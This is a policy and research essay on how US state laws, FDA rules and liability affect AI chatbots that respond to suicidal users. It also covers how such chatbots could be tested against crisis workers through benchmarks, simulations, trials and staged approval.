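The least controversial laws stop chatbots from posing as clinicians. The California Legislature's *Health care professions* (2025), known as AB 489, prohibits terms in an AI system's advertising or replies that imply a licensed person is providing the care, advice or assessment. It took effect in January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*. The licensing boards enforce it, and each use of a banned term is a separate violation.

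Nevada also forbids companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental-health care. Colorado forbids them from suggesting that a chat is as confidential as a session with a therapist. People in a crisis may disclose more if they believe it is.

None of this prevents good crisis support, since a chatbot can ask whether someone is safe without claiming any qualification. The table shows how each of the main laws would treat a chatbot that helps an adult write a safety plan.

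| Law | Main rule | Enforcement | Helping with a safety plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 Act | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation | Unclear |
| Nevada AB 406 | No AI "specifically programmed" for professional care | Up to $15,000 per violation | Unclear, and riskier after special training |
| Utah HB 452 | Disclosure and privacy rules for mental-health chatbots | Up to $2,500 per violation | Not banned by this law, but older licensing law may apply |
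| California SB 243 | Crisis protocol and referral | Private lawsuits | Probably allowed alongside a referral |
| California AB 489 | No implying that a licensed person is providing care | Licensing boards | Allowed if the chatbot makes no such claim |
| New York companion law | Protocol to detect and address suicidal thoughts, with referral | Attorney general | Probably allowed alongside a referral |
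| Colorado, 2026 Act | Limits on professionals' use of AI; no misleading claims | Licensing boards and consumer-protection law | Exempt if the tool doesn't diagnose or treat and gives a clear disclosure |

### One conversation in Illinois and California

Suppose the user who lost a job and feels like a burden is an adult in Chicago. A general-purpose chatbot asks whether they are thinking of suicide, and they answer yes. It gives them the 988 crisis line number, then helps them write a safety plan.

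The question and the referral are probably lawful in Illinois, because the chatbot hasn't diagnosed or treated anything. Gatekeepers also check whether someone needs urgent help. The safety plan is harder to classify. Hospitals use safety plans to prevent suicidal behaviour, so a regulator could argue that the chatbot was providing a service to "improve" the user's behavioural health. A disclaimer wouldn't settle this, because the ban covers providing therapy as well as advertising it.

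Two of the Act's exemptions come close to covering crisis support from a chatbot. One is for peer support, but the Act defines this as help from individuals who have experienced mental illness or addiction themselves, which a chatbot has not. The other is for self-help materials that are available to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. A blank safety plan that someone fills in alone would easily qualify, but a plan that a chatbot writes with the user, asking questions and suggesting answers, may go beyond self-help material.

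The company's best argument is that the broad reading covers too much. If every service that improves someone's mental health is therapy, an unlicensed crisis-line volunteer who writes a safety plan with a caller could be breaking the law unless they qualified as a peer, because the Act has no exemption for crisis lines. Legislators can hardly have intended that, and the Act's stated purpose includes respecting access to community-based support. A court might well agree, but a cautious lawyer could still advise the company to leave the safety plan out.

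If the user were in Los Angeles, the first issue would be whether SB 243 covers the chatbot. The law applies to systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT has a memory and many people confide in it, so the law probably covers it. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that the law may reach chatbots that weren't designed purely for social use.

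SB 243 would then require the referral, which the chatbot has given. Its other requirements are clumsily worded. The protocol has to prevent "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", and companies must report on any protocols that prohibit the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts. The law's purpose is to prevent suicide, and a safety plan serves that purpose, but a nervous reader could conclude from this wording that the chatbot shouldn't discuss suicide at all, even to ask about it. Adam's Law is clearer, since its crisis protocol for children is aimed at statements that *promote* suicide or self-harm.

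A chatbot could offer crisis support without breaching AB 489 as long as it didn't imply that a licensed person was assessing the user. But California's older licensing laws still reserve psychotherapy for licensed professionals, and neither of the 2025 laws defines when a chatbot would be practising it. From July 2027, the company would also have to decide whether drafting a safety plan for a 15-year-old amounted to "treating" a child, which Adam's Law also leaves open.

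### Could federal law override the states?

A proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years failed in 2025 (Digital Health Insights, *New Illinois law prevents AI from becoming your new therapist*, 2025). That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so companies still have to comply unless Congress acts or a court rules against the state.

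The order also asked officials to draft a national law that would override many state rules but leave child-safety laws in place. Adam's Law would therefore be less likely to be overridden than a ban such as Illinois's, which also covers adults. In mid-2026 MultiState described comprehensive federal legislation as stalled.

### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The agency judges intent mainly by what the maker claims. ChatGPT is sold for any use, so these rules generally do not cover it, even if a million people a week talk to it about suicide. They do cover an app sold as a treatment for depression. A company that advertised its chatbot as able to assess suicide risk would be much more likely to fall under the rules.

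In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed mental-health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The panel considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, then riskier versions, such as one sold without a prescription. Its advice doesn't bind the FDA, and the examples were products with a medical purpose, so the meeting did little to settle how the FDA would treat general-purpose chatbots.

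The FDA has since made some routes to market easier. In December 2025 it announced a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected makers of digital health devices, including some for mental health, offer their products before full authorisation while collecting data on patients. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products, which it mostly does not regulate. A chatbot would be much more likely to qualify as one if it claimed only to help people relax than if it claimed to prevent suicide.

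Regulating chatbots by their makers' claims can put stricter requirements on therapy products than on general-purpose ones. Woebot's maker shut down its therapy chatbot in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. ChatGPT needed no authorisation to talk to the same people. Adam's Law may narrow this gap a little, because it will allow a chatbot to diagnose or treat children only if its makers designed it for that and the FDA regulates it as a device.

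Britain and the European Union also judge software by its maker's intended purpose, so they leave a similar gap. The EU is stricter once software counts as a device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent body's approval, and it falls into the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death. A tool that decides which suicidal people need urgent help could well fall into that class.

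### Does liability push companies towards referral only?

American law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers, but someone who starts to help must do so with reasonable care. This gives companies a reason to limit what their chatbots do in a crisis. A chatbot that only gives a crisis number makes few decisions that a bereaved family could criticise. If it also asks about suicidal plans and intent and wrongly concludes that the danger is low, the family's lawyer can cite the exact message containing the mistake.

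The crisis laws add to this pressure because they specify the referral and little else. A company can easily prove that it displayed a hotline number but would struggle to prove that it handled a long conversation well. SB 243 also has no penalty for leaving a user alone after the referral. Someone who gives up after seeing the number is unlikely to sue, since they would have to show that a better reply would have made a difference.

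But giving only a hotline number isn't safe for the company either. The state attorneys general suing OpenAI accuse it of failing to discourage suicide as well as of promoting it. Companies could also be liable under Adam's Law for failing to act when a child is in danger. In product-liability cases, families can often argue that a safer design was available, and that argument will get stronger if other companies' chatbots start to provide good bridging support. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) also lists a new California law from that year that stops companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

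OpenAI, Google and Meta face much the same American law but have made different choices, so liability doesn't appear to settle the design. After the Raines sued, OpenAI added safety summaries and Trusted Contact and kept its rule against quitting the conversation. Google's policy in early 2026 was to redirect users without continuing the conversation, and Meta had its chatbots decline to discuss suicide with teenagers. The companies' lawyers may have given different advice, or the companies may have weighed it differently, and outsiders can't tell which. Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal caution limits how much AI companies share with one another about handling suicide and self-harm.

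Liability probably discourages full crisis intervention much more than bridging support, because only full intervention includes a formal risk assessment, which necessarily records the chatbot's judgment of how much danger someone was in.

Utah has tried a limited version of the safe harbour that some advocates propose. A company accused of breaking the state's licensing rules can defend itself by showing that it filed a safety policy and followed it. The policy must have licensed therapists help develop the chatbot, put users' safety ahead of engagement or profit, and include a way to respond in real time when someone is in acute danger. The defence applies only to licensing claims, so a family could still sue for negligence.

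The hardest condition requires the company to test, before release and regularly afterwards, whether the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. The requirement is sensible for a chatbot that does a therapist's work, but none of the benchmarks or trials described so far has made that comparison.

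## What would show that a chatbot is competent?

There is no agreed way for a company to compare its chatbot with a licensed therapist, as Utah's defence requires. A chatbot can take an exam, as therapists do, but a good result is weaker evidence of competence in a chatbot than in a person.

### Testing knowledge

Researchers often test human helpers with the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, or SIRI-2. It has 24 remarks by a suicidal person, each followed by two possible replies. In one item, a patient doubts that anyone cares whether they are alive. In one reply, the helper says that the patient sounds isolated, and in the other, the helper asks why they think nobody cares.

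The test-taker rates all 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total difference between these ratings and those of a panel of suicide experts, so lower is better. Someone who was one point off on every reply would score 48.

*Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation RAND, gave the test to three chatbots in July 2024 and compared the results with human scores from earlier studies.

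| Who took the test | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| American master's-level counsellors, after training | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Experienced crisis-line volunteers in Belgium | 47.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| American master's-level counsellors, before training | 54.7 |
| Psychiatrists in Italy | 55.7 |
| General practitioners in Italy | 91.1 |

These are impressive scores for models now more than two years old. But all three chatbots rated the replies too highly. GPT-4o rated 40 of the 48 replies higher than the experts did, and this overrating accounted for nearly all of its error.

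An exam score is a fair clue to how a counsellor would talk to a suicidal person, because a counsellor who scores well has probably also practised with people, whereas a language model can score well from text alone. NeuronFeed's *LLMs score 96 on CBT theory but fail clinical application* describes research in which models got up to 96 per cent on exam questions about cognitive behavioural therapy. In conversation, the same models mostly validated and reflected people's feelings, whatever the person needed.

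SIRI-2 also dates from 1997, so its questions, and perhaps the experts' ratings, may be in the models' training data. A knowledge test is therefore more useful for ruling out a chatbot than for approving one.

### Simulated patients and actors

Simulated conversations test whether a model can use what it knows. Developers can run thousands of them, so they are the best way to look for rare failures, but they can overstate how well a model performs. In the psychiatric-intake study by Schmidgall and colleagues, the AI grader scored models from 0 to 1. The trained model scored 0.34 higher than the untrained one with simulated patients, but only 0.21 higher when psychiatrists played the patients.

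The simulation correctly identified the better version, but it poorly predicted which patients the training would help. The correlation between the gain on a case in simulation and the gain on the same case with a psychiatrist was only 0.14.

Actors playing patients can misunderstand a question or take offence, as a real person might. They are also expensive and vary in how they play a part, according to *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026). The paper cites older research in which doctors interviewing such actors drew out about 55 per cent of the information that experts considered important. A chatbot that drew out 60 per cent would fall well short of a perfect score but do better than those doctors, so people should interview the same actors to provide a comparison.

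One team had a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each hold a 45-minute text conversation with a role-playing patient. According to Psychiatric News (2025), 75 mental-health professionals then rated the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* reports that 29 per cent considered the psychiatrist highly effective, while fewer than 10 per cent said the same of ChatGPT. The design is fair, but the study tested only one psychiatrist and an obsolete model, so it can't settle much.

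### Scoring a chatbot as a therapist

Researchers can also test a chatbot with real clients and score it on a scale made for human therapists. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 65 students with mild or moderate distress each had one 30-minute session with a therapy chatbot. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, where 40 out of 66 points usually counts as competent.

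The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, while human therapists in earlier studies averaged 40.3. It was better than the therapists at general skills such as showing empathy, but worse at identifying a client's key beliefs and adapting the treatment to the person.

Whether the chatbot scored worse than therapists overall depended on which human studies the researchers compared it with. *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, the researchers' own summary, reports that it scored significantly below therapists across all the studies. It scored about the same as therapists in the six best-conducted studies and higher than those in five medium-quality studies. The raters knew they were scoring an AI, and they used a scale designed for audio or video recordings.

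This scale would be a poor test for crisis work even with perfect raters. For example, it gives points for setting a session agenda, which a good crisis counsellor might never do. The researchers also excluded students with severe distress.

### Chatbots and crisis workers on the same cases

A more relevant test is to give chatbots and crisis workers the same cases. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 100 young people who had contacted krisenchat, a German crisis text service. Four counsellors from its suicide-prevention unit and an older open model, Mixtral, separately rated 16 risk factors in each case.

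Real transcripts avoid the problem of unrealistic patients. But a counsellor had already asked all the questions, so the model never had to win anyone's trust. The study also treated the majority view of the four counsellors as the right answer, so it could show how closely the model matched them but not whether it was better than they were.

To compare a chatbot with clinicians, researchers need an answer that comes from neither, such as what patients later report. Thomas and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-4 and clinicians predicted which patients had a suicide plan. GPT-4 identified 62 per cent of the patients who had one, and the clinicians identified 53 per cent. But about 40 per cent of GPT-4's positive predictions were wrong, compared with 30 per cent of the clinicians'. Missing fewer people seems worth some extra false alarms if a false alarm leads to a gentle question,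 but less so if it leads to a police visit.

### Where to set the pass mark

All these tests need a pass mark, but clinicians often disagree about the right answers. In the K-Bench study by Vowels and colleagues, pairs of clinicians agreed on the severity of suicide risk only 65.7 per cent of the time, so the typical clinician would fail a test that required a chatbot to match a clinician in 90 per cent of cases.

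Clinicians can disagree even more when they rate broad qualities. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session on how to use the scales. Only about 27 per cent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about those on most other subjects.

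One quality the psychiatrists rated was how clearly the chatbots stated their limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the replies a 2, because the chatbots didn't say outright that they were an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a chatbot to suggest professional help without claiming to provide therapy. Their average ratings were 2.1 and 3.8. If the pass mark were 3, the chatbots would fail by the first psychiatrist's ratings and pass by the second's. The average of the two, 2.97, reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion.

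Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists and found that each applied a coherent philosophy. One looked first at whether the reply could cause harm, another at whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third at whether it suited the person's culture. More raters would make the average rating more stable but wouldn't settle which philosophy is right.

Clinicians agree more when the questions are more specific. In the VERA-MH study, Bentley and colleagues had clinicians complete a form with 30 defined items. Their agreement was 0.77 on a statistic where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while Jafari's psychiatrists scored 0.15 on a version of the same statistic. The VERA-MH clinicians all worked for Spring Health, which may have made them more alike. Even so, the three who rated each conversation were unanimous on only three-quarters of the ratings. The most common disagreement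 was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

A pass mark for the total score is also hard to set. Rein and colleagues found that the median model on DistressBench met every criterion in only 2.3 per cent of conversations, and the best model in 40.4 per cent, so requiring perfection would fail every model. But when they ranked the 25 models, 13 of the 24 gaps between adjacent models were too small to rule out chance. A lower pass mark could therefore pass one model and fail another that was just as good.

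Strict pass marks make most sense for the few failures that nearly all clinicians consider dangerous, such as encouraging suicide or failing to point someone in immediate danger to emergency help. On matters of judgement, it is fairer to require the chatbot to do at least as well as crisis workers on the same cases. Rating an imminent risk as low should count far more heavily against the chatbot than rating it as high.

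### Can an AI do the marking?

Having clinicians read every test conversation would cost too much, so developers use LLM judges. These judges can agree with the clinicians' consensus more closely than the clinicians agree with one another. On VERA-MH, for instance, the main judge's agreement with the consensus was 0.81. This doesn't make the judge a better clinician, because a consensus smooths out individual quirks and is therefore easier to match than one clinician's ratings.

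The LLM judges also miss some dangerous replies, so a chatbot that passes their review may still have given some. Bentley and colleagues tested four judges, which caught between 77 and 85 per cent of the behaviour rated as having high potential for harm in the clinicians' consensus.

Schmidgall and colleagues found a similar weakness in their AI grader. It and the psychiatrists both usually preferred the trained model, but they agreed on only 41 of the 60 pairs of transcripts, slightly fewer than expected by chance given how often each preferred that model. An LLM judge may be good enough to compare two versions of a chatbot over hundreds of conversations without being reliable about any one of them. People should therefore read the conversations it flags, plus a random sample of those it passes.

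### How large a trial has to be

Supervised release, as with Therabot and Sona, is the first test with people who may really be in danger. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, but without a comparison group it can't show whether anyone was better off.

For that, researchers need a randomised trial. The number of people it needs depends on how common the outcome is and how much the chatbot changes it:

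people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that have the outcome. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the conventional 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 from the conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one.

Suppose 1 per cent of users attempt suicide within a year of getting only a referral, and better crisis support would reduce this to 0.75 per cent. The calculation is:

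7.85 × (0.00990 + 0.00744) ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 21,800 people per group

If the trial included only people at high risk, and the chatbot reduced suicidal behaviour from 5.29 to 3.03 per cent, as safety plans and follow-up calls did in the hospital study, the trial would need about 1,220 people per group. This number is much smaller because the outcome is more common and the effect is larger. But it would be optimistic to expect a chatbot to be as effective as staff who phoned their patients.

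These figures assume that everyone answers the follow-up questions. If only 41 per cent did, as on Koko, the first trial would have to recruit about 53,000 people per group. A trial measuring deaths would need about 220,000 people per group if one participant in a thousand would otherwise die and the chatbot prevented a quarter of those deaths.

### Outcomes that come sooner

A trial can be smaller if it measures a more common outcome. Suppose 20 per cent of users tell another person within a day of getting a referral, and 25 per cent do so after bridging support. A trial would need about 1,090 people per group to detect that difference.

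Whether people reach human help is a good outcome to measure because that is the purpose of bridging support, but the measure can be misleading. A company can record that someone pressed the button for a crisis line, but not whether anybody answered. Someone might also confide in a friend who reacts badly.

A user's distress an hour after a conversation is easier to measure. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviewed nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which found that suicidal distress fell after a call, although they measured it in very different ways. The same result would be less reassuring for a chatbot, because it might calm someone tonight but also become the only one they confide in. Clinicians also know that sudden calm after severe distress can be a warning sign.

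Researchers can estimate how well a conversation went without asking the person. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), a study of crisis counsellors who work by text, used a language model to read the last six turns of each conversation and rate the ending from 1 to 5. When the texter had stopped replying, the model gave a 3 or lower 94 per cent of the time. But these ratings can be wrong. A texter might stop replying because their sister has arrived, or send a polite thank-you to get away.

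A trial should therefore measure several of these outcomes, name the main one in advance, and check for self-harm months later. If distress fell but fewer people told anyone, that should count against the chatbot.

### A result that expires

A counsellor changes little in the month after qualifying, but a company may replace a chatbot's model in that time. Kelly and colleagues note that this rapid turnover limits how far their review of 29 papers applies to current chatbots. Judd and colleagues call for automated ways to re-test models after updates.

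A company could not repeat a trial of 43,600 people for every update, but it could use one large trial to test whether a way of responding helps people, then use simulations to check that each new version still responds that way. This would be much cheaper than repeating the trial, but it would depend on the simulations detecting any change that mattered.

Changing a chatbot's instructions can matter as much as changing its model. On K-Bench, Vowels and colleagues found that the same supportive instructions raised one model's score for handling risk by 18 points and lowered another's by 6. Approval should therefore cover a specific combination of model, instructions and settings. A business that builds its own app on an approved model would still need to test that app.

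General-purpose chatbots talk to almost anyone, in dozens of languages. Good results in English don't show that a chatbot will recognise a Polish idiom for wanting to die or know which services exist in Kraków. Local crisis workers would have to write and check the tests for each language.

Results for adults may not apply to children, and trials with children are harder to run. Researchers usually need a parent's permission, so a teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts from their parents may be unable to take part without the parents finding out.

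Testing a chatbot's memory requires more than one conversation. Vowels and colleagues suggest using repeated interactions to see whether a model returns to earlier risks, finishes a safety plan and follows up. A tester could have the same simulated person return every few days for two months, getting slightly worse each time, and record when the chatbot first responds to the decline.

Finally, developers may train models on the test, deliberately or by accident. Rein and colleagues published half of the DistressBench conversations and kept the other half private. If a model does much better on the public half, it was probably trained on those conversations. K-Bench keeps every conversation secret, which protects the test better but prevents outsiders from checking it. An independent body could keep the tests secret from developers but let qualified researchers inspect them.

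### Licences and audits

Some experts want to treat AI more like a practitioner than a product. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), for example, Bressman, Shachar and colleagues asked whether it is time to license AI. As with human practitioners, a licence for crisis work could require an exam and supervised practice and define what the chatbot may do, and a board could revoke it. A chatbot might be licensed to provide bridging support but not to assess risk.

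The comparison fails on the consequences of losing a licence. When a board suspends a psychologist, it disrupts care for perhaps a few dozen patients. Suspending ChatGPT's licence could suddenly change how it responds to more than a million people a week, so the board would need a safe alternative ready, such as the previous version.

Independent audits are easier to arrange, and some already happen. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic looked for patterns in users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised descriptions for its evaluation of dozens of models. Transluce used these descriptions to make its simulated users more realistic, without receiving the chats themselves. This protects users' privacy, but the auditor has to rely on the companies to describe their own data fairly.

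Voluntary audits can also come too late. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions, in January 2026. The first independent safety review appeared the following month and found that crisis alerts were inconsistent when users described specific plans for self-harm, according to *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health). A regulator could require such a review before launch and choose the auditor, so that companies couldn't pick a lenient one.

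Auditors need more than one benchmark. Bentley and colleagues warn against treating VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification, although their employer, Spring Health, wants buyers of AI tools to require it.

### Compared with whom?

A former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health argues in MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) that the question is whether chatbots make things better or worse, not whether tragedies occur. The answer depends on what people would have had instead.

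The highest standard for a chatbot is to perform as well as a skilled counsellor. Digital Health Insights reports that when researchers gave 16 licensed therapists the same scenarios as a set of chatbots, the therapists responded appropriately 93 per cent of the time. This standard is fair for a chatbot that will decide how urgent a case is, because it would be doing the counsellor's job. It is too demanding for one that only encourages people to call somebody, particularly at hours when no counsellor is available.

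A typical crisis line is the right comparison if people might use the chatbot instead of calling. The comparison should include the line's waiting times and unanswered calls. Showing that the chatbot is no worse would take a large trial. If 1 per cent of people attempted suicide after using either one, researchers would need about 24,900 people per group to rule out a rate of 1.25 per cent with the chatbot.

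Comparing a chatbot with no help at all sets the lowest standard. A chatbot could meet that standard and still harm people who would otherwise have phoned a friend. For a company deciding whether to add bridging support, the fairest comparison is still with its own chatbot giving only a referral. If the extra support kept some users from phoning a friend, the results of that comparison would include the harm.

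### Approval in stages

A regulator could combine these kinds of evidence in stages. The numbers in this sketch are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret simulations | 3,000 conversations involving immediate danger in each language, some spread over weeks | The chatbot encourages suicide or fails to direct someone to emergency help even once |
| 2. Actors | Chatbot and crisis workers talk to the same acted patients, and clinicians grade the transcripts without knowing which is which | The chatbot misses immediate danger more often than the crisis workers |
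| 3. Supervised release | A few thousand consenting adults use it, with clinicians on call | A dangerous failure occurs that the company can't explain and fix |
| 4. Randomised trial | Some users get bridging support and others only a referral | Self-harm rises, or fewer people reach human help |
| 5. General release | Auditors re-test every update and publish the results | Dangerous failures increase, in which case the company restores the previous version |

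The first stage uses 3,000 conversations because finding no failures in that many suggests that the true failure rate is below about one in a thousand. That could still mean many failures at ChatGPT's scale, so a chatbot shouldn't go straight from simulations to general release. An independent committee should watch the trial's results as they come in, since the company has an interest in continuing the trial.

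A chatbot that passed every stage would be approved only for bridging support. To assess risk or write safety plans, it would have to repeat the stages, with a trial that compared it to a crisis line.

People in crisis will go on using whatever chatbot is already on their phones even if a chatbot trial stops, whereas patients can't get an unapproved drug at the chemist's when a drug trial stops. A regulator should therefore put existing chatbots through the first stage too, including those that only give a hotline number.
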